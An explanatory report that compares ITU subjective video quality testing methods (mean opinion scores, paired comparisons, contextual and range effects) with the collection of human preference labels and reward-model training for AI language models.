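# What subjective video quality testing can teach the collection of AI preference labels

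## What is a subjective quality test, and what is a preference label?

A subjective quality test is an experiment in which a panel of people watch or listen to recordings and grade how good each one looks or sounds. Broadcasters, telephone companies and designers of video compression have run such tests for decades, often to find out how far they can degrade a signal before the audience minds. A preference label is a record that a person judged one output of an AI model better than another. Developers of chatbots and image generators collect these labels in large numbers and train their models on them. The person who judges is called an observer, a subject or an assessor in broadcast standards, and an annotator or labeller in AI papers. In this report, "rater" means any of these.

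### Why broadcasters needed panels

Instruments can measure the quality of a television picture without anyone looking at it. The simplest measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), averages the squared differences between the pixels of the original and processed pictures and compares the result with the largest value a pixel can take. PSNR gives an error in a clear sky the same weight as an equal error in the leaves of a tree, though a viewer may notice the first and miss the second. ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), the current edition of the standard known as BT.500, justifies using panels of viewers on the grounds that objective measurement may never fully characterise a system, so human judgements have to supplement it.

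A large trial at the end of the 1990s showed how far short the instruments fell. Ten proponents, including NASA and the Japanese broadcaster NHK, each submitted a program for predicting viewers' opinions from the video signal. *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (VQEG, 2000) compares the predictions of nine of the programs with 26,715 votes from panels at eight laboratories, who watched 20 source clips that had passed through 16 video systems. Seven or eight of the nine, depending on the metric, performed about equally well, and they were statistically no better than PSNR. VQEG declined to propose any of them for standardisation. Later programs were included in standards, but when ITU (2012) recommended one for high-definition television, it still warned that the program "cannot be used to replace subjective testing".

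Broadcasters also needed panels in different countries to work alike. To plan a network, an engineer has to know how much each kind of transmission fault bothers viewers. In a *Letter to the Editor* (1975), the British telecommunications researcher J. W. Allnatt complained that nobody could compare or verify results while laboratories worked under "motley conditions". He thought a specification that was "not quite ideal" was worth accepting if most experimenters would adopt it. The International Radio Consultative Committee (CCIR) was then the radio arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and the survey of national practice in its *Broadcasting Service (Television)* (1975) supports his complaint. Laboratories had used scales with five, six and seven grades, and panels of anything from half a dozen people to about 200. A 5 meant "excellent" on one of the five-grade scales and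 "poor" on one of the six-grade scales.

### Who writes the standards

CCIR had been studying the problem since about 1960, and in 1974 its assembly in Geneva adopted Recommendation 500, the first edition of BT.500. Mitsuhashi, in *A short history of the subjective assessment method of picture quality (1)*, counts about three pages in that edition. Its stated purpose was to find the largest impairment that viewers would tolerate, since perfect pictures cost money. The 2002 edition had about 48 pages, and much of the added text covered digital pictures, new test methods and the analysis of results, which the first edition had left out. The tests' purpose had also widened by 1992, when CCIR's *Subjective assessment methods for image quality in high-definition television* described panels as "a vital element" in designing and choosing a whole new television system. The 2023 edition is the sixteenth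 version. Its first part sets general requirements for rooms, screens, raters and statistics, its second describes the test methods, and its third adapts them to particular image formats and applications.

ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, calls its standards "recommendations". Member states approve the radio ones, but nobody has to follow them, as ITU explains. Their authority comes from the engineers who write them and the laboratories that use them. Study Group 6 of ITU's radio sector maintains BT.500. Study Group 12 of the telecommunication sector maintains a second standard, P.910. Study Group 12's June 2026 meeting drew 202 participants from 53 countries, according to ITU's *Executive Summary, SG12, June 2026* (2026).

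P.910 dates back to at least 1996, and ITU approved the latest revision, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2026), on 29 July 2026. The two standards overlap considerably. BT.500 centers on television and specifies the screen, lighting and viewing distance in detail for both a laboratory and a simulated living room. P.910 covers video, audio and the two together, for multimedia as well as television. According to ITU's summary of the revision, its uses include comparing devices, or comparing one device across several environments. Both standards deal with one-way material, which people watch or hear without replying.

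### A small quality test

Suppose a broadcaster wants to cut the bit rate of a codec, the software that compresses video for transmission, from 6 to 2 megabits per second. The test begins with source material: clean, undamaged clips, in this case one of a football match and one of an interview. Each setting of the codec is a condition. Running both clips through both conditions produces four processed clips, and each of these is an item, meaning one thing that a rater judges at a time. Five raters grade every item from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), with these invented results:

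| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, 2 Mb/s | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Football, 6 Mb/s | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Interview, 2 Mb/s | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Interview, 6 Mb/s | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 |

The last column holds the mean opinion score (MOS), which is an ordinary average. If N raters give an item the scores u1, u2 and so on up to uN, then

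MOS = (u1 + u2 + … + uN) / N

Averaging again over the clips gives each condition a score, 2.8 for the low bit rate and 4.1 for the high one. In general, J conditions applied to K clips with R repetitions make J × K × R presentations, here 2 × 2 × 1 = 4.

The choice of clips affects the result in this example. The cut lowers the interview's score by 0.8 of a grade and the football's by 1.8, so a broadcaster that tested only interviews would think the cut did little harm to quality. Where content affects the result, ITU asks in BT.500 for at least four clips, half of them definitely demanding and half moderately so. This is because an analyst can allow for the difficulty of hard clips when interpreting the results, but cannot extrapolate from easy clips to hard ones.

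A MOS also has no fixed meaning outside its own test. Ratings shift with the range of quality a panel sees, so a 3.6 from one laboratory may not match a 3.6 from another. BT.500 therefore advises against reading most ratings in absolute terms. Every mean must come with a confidence interval, a range showing how far the mean might lie from the score a very large panel would give.

In some methods, the rater grades one item at a time. In others, the rater also sees the original or compares two items. The 1974 edition already contained a seven-grade scale for comparing pictures.

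### From a preference label to a trained model

Developers of language models mostly ask people to compare answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which teaches it what people write but little about which answer a user would prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to supply that information.

Collecting a preference label starts with a prompt, such as a request to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. A language model writes two responses. A rater reads both and picks the better one, sometimes adding how much better it is, and that choice is the preference label. The developer repeats this over many prompts and uses the labels to train a second model, called the reward model, which is often a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. Training adjusts the reward model until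 it tends to give higher numbers to the responses that raters preferred.

Training then continues without the raters. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because a reward model's scores become less reliable on text unlike anything the raters judged. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the labelled pairs, but the best-known method for this uses the same formula for turning choices into scores.

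That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r, and it gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If rA = 2 and rB = 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that A wins is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. A should therefore win about 73 out of 100 such judgements. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The formula uses only the difference, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction. A reward of 2 therefore means as little on its own as a MOS of 3.6 from an unknown laboratory.

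In training, the reward model's penalty for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The gradient, which determines how strongly training adjusts the two scores, is also larger if the rater chose B (0.73 against 0.27). Labels to which the model gave a low probability therefore change it most, whether they reflect a real error in its scores or a misclick by the rater.

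### How the two practices correspond

Most of the parts of a quality test have a recognisable counterpart in preference labelling:

| Video quality test | Preference labelling |
|---|---|
| Source clip | Prompt |
| Codec at one setting | One version of a model |
| Processed clip | Response |
| A rater's grade or comparison | Preference label |
| Program that predicts viewers' scores | Reward model |

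The first row is the loosest fit, because a source clip is both the input to the codec and the picture that the output should resemble, while a prompt is only an input. There is no undamaged original of the sky-is-blue answer to compare a response with, so a method that shows raters the original has no obvious equivalent for open-ended text. The second row differs too, because a language model usually picks its words at random from a range of likely ones. The same prompt can produce a good response and then a poor one, whereas running a clip twice through the same codec at the same setting should give the same result.

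The parallel in the last row is closer than it may seem, because VQEG's ten proponents were trying to build what AI developers would now call a reward model for video. Such a program predicts what people would think of a given output. But broadcast engineers use these programs alongside panels, to monitor a transmission or test equipment, whereas in RLHF the reward model replaces the raters throughout the last stage of training.

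The two also differ in what the rater has to judge. A viewer can grade a compressed clip by looking at it, but reading a response may not be enough to grade it, because a well-written response can be false. ITU's engineers have begun to address this. ITU's *Subjective quality evaluation of text-based chatbots* (2022) covers how users experience the quality of a chatbot service. A newer project, ITU's *Subjective evaluation of text quality in passive applications* (2026), should produce a method by December 2027 for judging the grammar, tone and truthfulness of machine-written summaries and translations, but it excludes chatbots.

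### Many ratings of few items, or one label on each of many

The difference with the widest consequences is how many judgements each practice collects per item. VQEG's trial used 20 clips and 16 systems, which could make at most 320 processed clips, so its 26,715 votes average at least 83 per processed clip. An RLHF team collecting the same number of judgements would often gather one label on each of 26,715 different pairs.

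A subjective quality test has one unknown per item, its score, which the panel estimates from the ratings of that item alone. The result is a table of scores for the clips and conditions tested. Developers who ask people to compare two finished models want much the same thing. An RLHF team collecting training data instead wants a function that gives sensible scores to responses no rater has seen, so the score of any particular labelled response hardly matters.

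If 100 raters compare A with B and 73 choose A, the best-fitting gap between their scores under the Bradley–Terry formula is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. This estimate needs no data from other pairs. With a single label in favour of A, the formula has no best-fitting gap, because widening the gap always makes the recorded choice more probable. The reward model still arrives at a moderate gap because it scores every response with the same function, and labels on similar pairs pull that function in opposite directions. Its estimate of the gap between A and B therefore comes largely from other pairs.

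A subjective quality test also shows whether raters agreed, because a panel rates each item. An RLHF dataset can contain the same record, that somebody preferred A, for a pair that would split 100 raters 73 to 27 and for a pair on which all 100 would agree.

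## Should raters score one output or compare two?

Raters can judge an item alone, against the original or against another version. Four of BT.500's eight test methods cover these main approaches. The choice of method affects how long a test takes, how much raters' answers vary, and whether the result is a position on a scale or only a ranking.

### The four designs as a rater meets them

In a typical single-stimulus trial, the rater sees a grey screen for 3 seconds, a clip for 10 seconds, and then a grey screen for another 10 seconds while voting. The usual grades are excellent (5), good (4), fair (3), poor (2) and bad (1). P.910 calls this method absolute category rating. Test designers can include the undamaged original among the clips as a hidden reference, which raters grade without knowing what it is.

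In the double-stimulus impairment scale method, the rater knows which version is the original. The rater watches it for 10 seconds, sees 3 seconds of grey, watches the processed version for 10 seconds and then has 5 to 11 seconds to grade the impairment. The rater grades only the processed version, as 5 (imperceptible), 4 (perceptible but not annoying), 3 (slightly annoying), 2 (annoying) or 1 (very annoying).

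With the double-stimulus continuous quality scale, the rater sees an original and a processed version of a clip in random order, without knowing which is which. The rater grades each version by marking a vertical line, with labels from "excellent" to "bad" alongside as a guide. The analyst converts each mark to a number from 0 to 100 and keeps only the difference between the two. If one rater gives the original 82 and the processed clip 61, and a stricter rater gives them 62 and 41, both record a difference of 21. A panel watching ten-second clips may see each pair twice and vote during the repeat.

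Stimulus comparison needs no original. The rater sees any two versions and rates one against the other: much worse (−3), worse (−2), slightly worse (−1), the same (0), slightly better (+1), better (+2) or much better (+3). The clips play side by side on two matched screens, or one after the other on a single screen, in which case ITU advises putting each version first equally often. BT.500 also allows simpler questions, including a forced choice, in which the rater must pick one of the two.

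### What each design costs

Comparing every pair of n conditions takes n(n − 1)/2 trials. Ten conditions therefore need 45 comparisons but only 10 ratings, and an eleventh condition would add ten comparisons and one rating. With BT.500's typical timings, one rater would need this long to judge ten versions of a single clip:

| Design | Seconds per trial | Trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stimulus | 23 | 10 | 3 min 50 s |
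| Impairment scale | 28 to 34 | 10 | 4 min 40 s to 5 min 40 s |
| Continuous quality scale, pairs shown twice | 54 to 60 | 10 | 9 to 10 min |
| Comparison, two screens | 23 | 45 | 17 min 15 s |
| Comparison, one screen | 33 | 45 | 24 min 45 s |

BT.500 limits a session to about half an hour. Comparisons on one screen would take nearly that long for a single clip, while single-stimulus rating would cover seven clips in the same time.

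Raters don't have to compare every pair. ITU suggests dividing the pairs among raters or testing only a sample of them. A test designer can also use a sorting algorithm to choose each new pair based on the rater's earlier answers, which reduces the number of comparisons to roughly n log n for n items. Sorting assumes that a rater who prefers A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C, but raters often break that rule when the items are similar.

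The workload is different for preference labels. A developer with two responses to each prompt needs either two ratings or one comparison, and the rater has to read both responses either way. Comparisons take much more work only if the developer wants to rank many responses to the same prompt.

### Experiments that compared the methods

Pinson and Wolf (2003), in *Comparing Subjective Video Quality Testing Methodologies*, tested whether a quick method could reproduce the results of slower ones. They took 185 clips from six earlier experiments, three of which had used the comparison scale, two the continuous quality scale and one a slider that viewers moved as they watched. A new panel of 20 viewers saw each clip once and rated it with a slider, with the originals hidden among the clips. Pinson and Wolf took the slider's final position for each clip, subtracted the viewer's score for the original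 and compared the results with the old scores. The correlation was 0.936, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They had first stretched and shifted each old set of scores to fit the new scale, so the correlation measures agreement on the clips' relative positions, not their absolute grades.

Two of the six experiments came from VQEG's trial. Four laboratories had run one of these, and Pinson and Wolf compared the slider scores with each laboratory's results. The slider scores correlated with those of three laboratories at 0.90 to 0.93, while those three correlated with one another at 0.91 to 0.94. Changing the method therefore made hardly more difference than changing the laboratory. The fourth laboratory was an outlier in every comparison, and Pinson and Wolf knew of no documented reason. They noticed that raters using the continuous quality scale sometimes swapped their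 two marks. For one clip, the difference between the marks was around 77 for most raters but −75 for one.

Research in Japan also found that the methods mostly agree. In 2010, Toshiko Tominaga and three co-authors reported very high correlations among eight methods of rating mobile video. *Performance Comparisons of Subjective Quality Assessment Methods for Video* (Tominaga, Masuda and colleagues, 2014) compared five methods at each of two picture sizes and again found high correlations. The impairment scale was the most statistically reliable method for high-definition video, while plain single-stimulus rating was the most reliable for small, low-resolution video. The single-stimulus methods were the quickest.

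Methods that agree on the average ranking may need different numbers of judgements to reach it. *Comparison of Four Subjective Methods for Image Quality Assessment* (Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk, 2012) tested this with ten photographs, each compressed at three levels and sharpened at three levels. Seventeen people rated the images, one at a time in one experiment and paired with the original in another. Eleven people had to choose the better of two images in a third experiment and, in a fourth, marked on a continuous line how much better one image was than the other. Everyone did each of their experiments three times.

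To compare methods that use different scales, Mantiuk and colleagues divided the difference between two conditions' scores by the standard deviation of the judgements. The larger the result, the fewer judgements are needed to detect the difference. Forced choice did significantly better than both kinds of rating. An experimenter would need about 29 forced choices, or 66 single-stimulus ratings, for an 80% chance of detecting the typical difference between medium and light compression. No method was practical for differences that were nearly invisible. For one photograph of sailing boats, detecting the difference between two compression levels would have taken more than 2,700 forced choices.

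Rating both an image and its original took longer than rating the image alone and was no more sensitive. Mantiuk and colleagues suggest that the second rating made the task harder, which cancelled the benefit of seeing the original. Forced choice was also fast, because raters could answer as soon as they saw a difference. In half an hour, a rater could compare ten conditions on 34 photographs by forced choice with a sorting algorithm choosing the pairs, but on only 21 by single-stimulus rating. This advantage would shrink for video and text, because a rater has to watch both clips or read both responses.

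ITU's BT.500 says that all the methods have strengths and limitations, so it does not recommend one over the others and suggests that it may be unwise to rely heavily on a single one. The impairment scale needs an original, and it works best when the clips range from no visible damage to severe damage. The continuous quality scale suits tests that cannot cover that range. The methods also differ in how much the surrounding clips influence a rating. Tominaga and colleagues found that the most reliable method changed with the size of the picture, which suggests that ITU was right not to recommend a single method.

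### Ties and the strength of a preference

A forced choice between two equally good items makes the rater guess. A large panel's guesses will split roughly evenly, which reveals the tie, but if only one rater judges each pair, the guess enters the dataset as an ordinary preference. A developer can avoid this by letting raters declare a tie, but must then decide what to do with the ties.

The simplest way to handle ties is to discard them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, did this before training a reward model, because the usual training objective requires each pair to have a winner. Their labels came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and they discarded the 47% that were ties.

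A tie suggests that the two scores should be close. In *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*, Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2025) asked 459 people which of two compressed images was more distorted and counted each "not sure" as half a vote for each image. A reward model could apply the same simple rule by setting the penalty for a tie to the average of the penalties for the two possible choices. That average is 0.69 if the model gives the responses equal scores, 0.81 if their scores differ by 1 and 1.55 if they differ by 3, so training would pull the scores of tied responses together.

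A more formal alternative is the Davidson model, which extends Bradley–Terry by giving ties a probability of their own. If g is the gap between the two scores, then

P(tie) = ν / (exp(g/2) + exp(−g/2) + ν)

where ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how readily raters declare ties and the analyst estimates it from the data. With ν = 1, raters call a third of equal pairs a tie, and about 18% of pairs with a gap of 3.

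Ties also cause trouble when several raters have judged the same pair and the analyst wants a single verdict. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons of responses from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point preference scale. Under one hypothetical rule for resolving the labels, which favoured A over a tie and a tie over B, the correlation (Kendall's τ) between two rankings of the six models fell to 0.467. This means that the rankings ordered four of the 15 possible pairs of models differently. The opposite rule, which favoured B, caused no such drop. An arbitrary choice of rule can therefore change which model appears to be better.

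In some language-model datasets, raters also record how strongly they prefer a response. They use a seven-point scale that runs from one response being much better, through about the same, to the other being much better, which is almost identical to BT.500's comparison scale. A developer can use these ratings in the Bradley–Terry penalty by subtracting a margin from the gap between the two responses' scores before calculating the probability, with a larger margin for a stronger preference. If the preferred response leads by 1, the penalty is 0.31 with no margin, 0.69 with a margin of 1 and 1.31 with a margin of 2. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart for pairs that the rater found very unequal.

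It is less clear whether raters can report the strength of a preference accurately. In the experiment by Mantiuk and colleagues, marking the size of the difference took longer than a forced choice and was no more sensitive. The marks also didn't add up: a rater's difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C rarely equalled the difference between A and C. The researchers therefore used only the differences between images next to each other in the ranking. However, their panel judged the same images repeatedly, so the forced choices alone were enough to show which differences were large. When only one rater sees each pair, the reported strength is the only sign of how clear the preference was, so it may be more useful.

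### When ratings and comparisons conflict

People tend to agree more when they compare than when they rate. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on each quality. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons in a control that equalised the number of judgements. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports the same pattern for captions, which raters also judged faster by comparison.

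One likely reason is that a comparison removes differences in how people use a scale. An expert who never gives a 5 and an expert who gives many can still prefer the same painting. Ratings also produce accidental ties, because a rater who slightly prefers one response to another may give both a 5.

That second effect explains much of a frequently cited conflict between ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 7 for answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and separately asked which of two answers was better or whether they were equal. They then checked whether the higher-rated answer was also the preferred one. For 500 pairs judged by people, the two methods produced different results about 60% of the time. But in 45.0% of the 500 pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in only 14.2%.

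Ordinary disagreement between raters could account for the rest. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others. They gave full credit for the same verdict and half credit when only one side said "equal", and agreement came to 62.7%. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives 63.1% (40.6% identical verdicts plus half of the 45.0% where only one said "equal"). By this measure, ratings conflicted with comparisons no more than one person's choices conflicted with those of other people.

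The choice of method mattered more when Bansal and colleagues evaluated trained models. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new prompts. People then compared the chosen answers with those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model. Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers instead, the order reversed, with gains over plain Alpaca of 5.0 points for ratings and 4.3 for comparisons. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each way of evaluating favours models trained on the same kind of label. Their evidence supports this only for comparisons, since a difference of 0.7 points on 553 prompts could easily be chance. That is still a reason to be careful when a developer uses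 comparisons both to train a model and to measure its success.

Higher agreement among raters does not make their answers right, because they may all be responding to something irrelevant. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features sway four language models used as judges. They had another model rewrite the response that a judge had ranked lower, with instructions to make it sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing the facts. The judge changed its verdict in about 35% of cases when comparing two responses, and in 9% when scoring each one alone.

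The scoring judges gave many identical scores, which could also explain why they rarely changed their verdicts. When two responses had both followed all their formatting instructions, the judges gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also tested responses that broke their instructions. The scoring judges still identified the better response after the worse one was made more assertive, while the comparing judges often failed to, so the scoring judges' steadiness did not come merely from failing to distinguish between responses.

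These judges were machines, but *JudgmentBench* (2026) offers some evidence that people have a similar weakness. Its human raters compared outputs of different quality levels, such as excellent and good, and tended to prefer the better one. For 300 of the comparisons, the researchers regenerated the lower-quality output to reverse which output was longer, then had people judge the pairs again. On one assumption about how the effects combine, length accounted for about 66% of the raters' original advantage over chance in picking the better output.

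Raters notice smaller differences when they compare two responses than when they score each one separately, but they react to differences in length and tone as well as quality. For training data, where a developer needs to know which of two responses to favour, the extra sensitivity probably justifies the risk that length or tone will sway the choice, especially if the developer also controls for length. Scoring each response separately looks safer when the criterion is definite, such as whether a response followed its instructions.

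### Judging without an original

Both double-stimulus methods depend on an original that everyone accepts as undamaged. The ITU says it is "crucial to obtain stable results" that the original has no defects.

Most generated output has no such original, so raters can't use the impairment scale and analysts can't subtract each rater's score for the original. That subtraction cancels some of the rater's strictness and some of the effect of the content, as with the two raters who both recorded a loss of 21. *Perceptual Visual Quality Assessment* (Zhou, Amirpour and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference score as a less biased measure of damage. When Pinson and Wolf left out the subtraction, the share of variation that their slider scores explained fell by about five percentage points. The original also marks the top of the scale, so a rater who gives it a poor grade has probably misunderstood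 the task. No response to a prompt is as certain to deserve full marks.

For single-stimulus tests without a reference, one ITU standard cites research that found an 11-grade numerical scale more sensitive and stable than the alternatives tested. But the 2023 edition of another, P.910, lists adding grades among the "controversial changes" to its methods, so the two standards do not give developers a clear answer. Even with more grades, the scale would still lack a reference to define its top.

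Comparing two responses to the same prompt avoids the problem because each response serves as the reference for the other. It also controls for the prompt's difficulty. However, the result is purely relative. A rater who picks the better of two bad answers produces the same label as one who picks the better of two excellent answers, and comparisons within each prompt cannot show whether the winner for one prompt is better than the loser for another.

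A fixed model can provide a common reference, as DaVinci-003 did for Bansal and colleagues. Every new model answers the same prompts, and its score is the share of comparisons it wins against the reference. This works well while the new model and the reference are close in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point gain in quality raises the win rate from 50% to 73% for a model level with the reference, but only from 95% to 98% for a model already three points above it. As models improve, developers have to replace the reference, and scores against the old and new references are not comparable.

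Another substitute is a set of items whose quality is already agreed. Zhao and colleagues picked paintings that their experts had rated almost unanimously and used them as anchors. The comparisons determined the order of the paintings, and the anchors fixed the position of that order on the scale from 1 to 5. Two statistical methods gave scores that differed by 0.157 of a grade on average, against 0.282 without anchors. Some of this improvement follows from the design, because both methods pulled the anchor paintings towards the same target scores. The anchors also represent only what five experts agreed on. Even so, this substitute is the closest to broadcast practice, and a developer could create anchors for text by having several raters grade a small set of responses.

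A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, so it replaces the original with a description. *JudgmentBench* tested rubrics with human raters, and about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. When a criterion did separate two outputs, the better output usually earned more points. A rubric can therefore show whether an answer meets known requirements, but it leaves many pairs undecided, and raters would still have to compare those directly.

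Raters can check some generated output against its source, such as a summary against the document, a translation against the original text, or an edited photograph against the unedited one. For such output, developers could adapt the method that Jenadeleh and colleagues used for compressed images, in which raters compared two versions and could switch to the original at any time. Raters could use a source document to see which of two summaries left out or invented more, but not to grade style or length, because the document is not itself an ideal summary.

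## How do order and surrounding items change a judgement?

A rater who has just watched ten nearly perfect clips will probably grade a mediocre one more harshly than a rater who has just watched ten poor ones. In BT.500, the ITU calls this a contextual effect, meaning that the order and severity of the impairments in a session influence the grade for any one picture. Developers who collect preference labels face the same problem, because they pool judgements that raters made in different sessions, sometimes months apart and with different responses around them.

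### One picture, two grades

An American experiment in ITU's *Reports of the CCIR, 1990* (1990) shows how much the surrounding pictures can change a grade. Sixty-seven people used the five-grade quality scale in two tests about five weeks apart. In one, all the pictures were good to excellent, from ordinary colour television up to high definition. The other added noisy pictures to widen the range. The weakest of the good pictures averaged 1.88 ("poor") without the noisy pictures and 3.56 ("good") with them. The 11 high-school students on the panel hardly changed their grades, but that is a small group.

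The words on the scale did little to keep the grades from shifting. In a related experiment, viewers saw only studio-quality and high-definition pictures, then marked on a line whichever of the scale's words described what they had seen. Every viewer marked all the words, including "bad" and "poor", but when asked, they said none of the pictures had been bad or poor.

Psychologists explain such shifts with range-frequency theory, which Allen Parducci developed from 1963 onwards. As Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) describe it, a rating is a compromise between two tendencies. People assign each grade an equal share of the range of quality, but they also try to use every grade equally often.

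Suppose a session has 11 items, the worst with a quality of 0 and the best with 100, and one item has a quality of 50. The first tendency would put that item at 3, the middle of a five-grade scale. Under the second, its grade depends on how many of the other ten items are worse. It would get 1.8, a fifth of the way up the scale, if two are worse, and 4.2 if eight are. A rater who gives the two tendencies equal weight would grade the item 2.4 in the first case and 3.6 in the second, although the item and the two extremes are the same in both.

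### Which methods resist the effect

BT.500 summarises tests in which four laboratories in different countries checked three methods for contextual effects. The laboratories compressed the test video with MPEG coding and reduced its horizontal resolution. Each of two test series contained the same four basic conditions and six others, which had weak impairments in one series and strong impairments in the other. The laboratories then compared the scores of two of the basic conditions across the series, since any difference had to come from the surrounding items.

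Tests showed no contextual effect for the continuous quality scale, some effect for a comparison method, and the strongest effect for the impairment scale with each pair shown twice. A picture's grade could fall when most of the impairments shown were weak and rise when most were strong. ITU concludes that the continuous quality scale is the best of the three at minimising this effect. VQEG had already chosen that scale for its first trial for this reason, according to its *Subjective Test Plan* (1999), and chose it again for the second phase.

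This method's advantage comes partly from subtracting one mark from the other, which cancels any strictness that surrounding items add to both. The subtraction does not correct for a rater who spreads the same judgements over more of the scale. If the rater used 1.5 times as much of it, a difference of 21 would become about 32.

That may be why an earlier French experiment, in ITU's 1990 volume, had a less favourable result. Panels of at least 15 people judged still pictures from several codecs, first over a small range of quality and then over a larger one that included added noise. Scores on the continuous quality scale were not comparable between the two ranges, even when expressed as differences from the original picture's score. Magnitude estimation, in which raters choose their own number for the first picture and give later ones numbers in proportion, did produce comparable scores.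 ITU concluded at the time that double-stimulus scores from different laboratories were comparable only if the range of impairments was the same.

The four-laboratory result is therefore weaker support for the continuous quality scale than it looks, and its size is unknown. BT.500 gives no scores and refers readers to Report BT.1082. But the edition in force, ITU's *Studies toward the unification of picture assessment methodology* (1990), predates the MPEG coding used in the experiment and does not include the experiment.

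It matters for preference labels that context also affected comparisons. ITU describes the method only as "a comparison method", so raters may have graded the size of the difference instead of choosing a winner. Choosing a winner should be less affected by context because it doesn't involve a rating scale, but context can still change which attributes people care about. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* notes that psychologists have found context effects in choices as well as in ratings. For example, people choosing between the same two apartments can reverse their preference when the spread of rents among the other apartments changes.

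### Speech listeners stretch the scale

The clearest measurements of stretching come from synthetic speech. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) builds on a large test in which listeners rated 187 systems, including recordings of real people. It reports four new tests, which used only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 of those systems respectively. In the new tests, 200 new listeners rated samples from the original test on a scale from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). If listeners had a fixed standard, narrowing the selection would not have changed the scores.

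In the original test, nobody had given a 1 to any sample from the top 11 systems. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s. The worst-ranked system's score fell by 1.28 grades, while a professional audiobook reader's rose by 0.15. This pattern suggests range-equalising bias, the tendency to use the whole scale whatever the quality of the items, because a stricter panel would have marked everything down. Choosing systems for their high scores would also cause some decline, since luck contributes to a high score, but with 304 ratings per system in the original test, luck could hardly explain a drop of a full grade.

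Listeners still gave high grades more often than low ones, so they had not stretched the scale completely and seem to have kept some sense of absolute quality. The largest fall in any system's grade was 1.05, 1.11, 0.89 and 1.28 in the four tests, so it did not grow steadily as the selection narrowed. Cooper and Yamagishi therefore expect that a system could lose up to about a grade in any narrower test.

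Stretching the scale also made small differences easier to detect. Among the top 11 systems, the original test found significant differences in only 2 of the 55 pairs, while the narrowest test found them in 25. Extra data does not explain the gain, because the test with 93 systems had less than half as many ratings per system as the original and still found significant differences in 11 pairs.

Adding better systems to a test lowers the scores of older ones. Cooper and Yamagishi cite a retest of three systems from a 2013 speech competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems kept their order, but their scores fell by a full grade, and the difference between two of them was no longer significant. Reported scores for Tacotron 2, a Google speech system, also fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Those tests differed in their listeners, sentences and training data,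 so the decline may have several causes, but we would expect it if researchers kept comparing the system with better ones.

### How broadcasters limit the effect

BT.500's first countermeasure is to include the full range of quality in every session. For the impairment scale, the ITU recommends a range wide enough that most raters use all five grades and the average grade over the whole experiment is close to 3. Experimenters should also avoid implying that the worst picture in a session must get the lowest grade.

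A full range of quality makes separate tests more comparable, but the speech results show that it also makes each test less sensitive. A developer needs the wide range to track quality over several years, but would learn more from a narrow one when choosing between two similar models.

If the conditions under test cover only part of the quality range, the experimenter can add anchors, which are items at the extremes of the scale. With direct anchoring, the experimenter tells raters that these items are the extremes. With indirect anchoring, the anchors appear throughout the session without labels.

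Anchors help keep ratings stable, but they do not hold the whole scale in place. In French experiments that ITU reported in 1990, 20 groups of ten people rated pictures either alone or after an identified original. When the picture being rated was itself the original, it averaged 4.88 after the identified original and 4.56 alone. The range of impairments in the session still affected ratings under both methods. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a similar result for audio, where scores changed with the proportion of good and bad samples although the anchors stayed the same. Range-frequency theory predicts this, because anchors can hold the ends of the range in place while the mix of items between them still varies.

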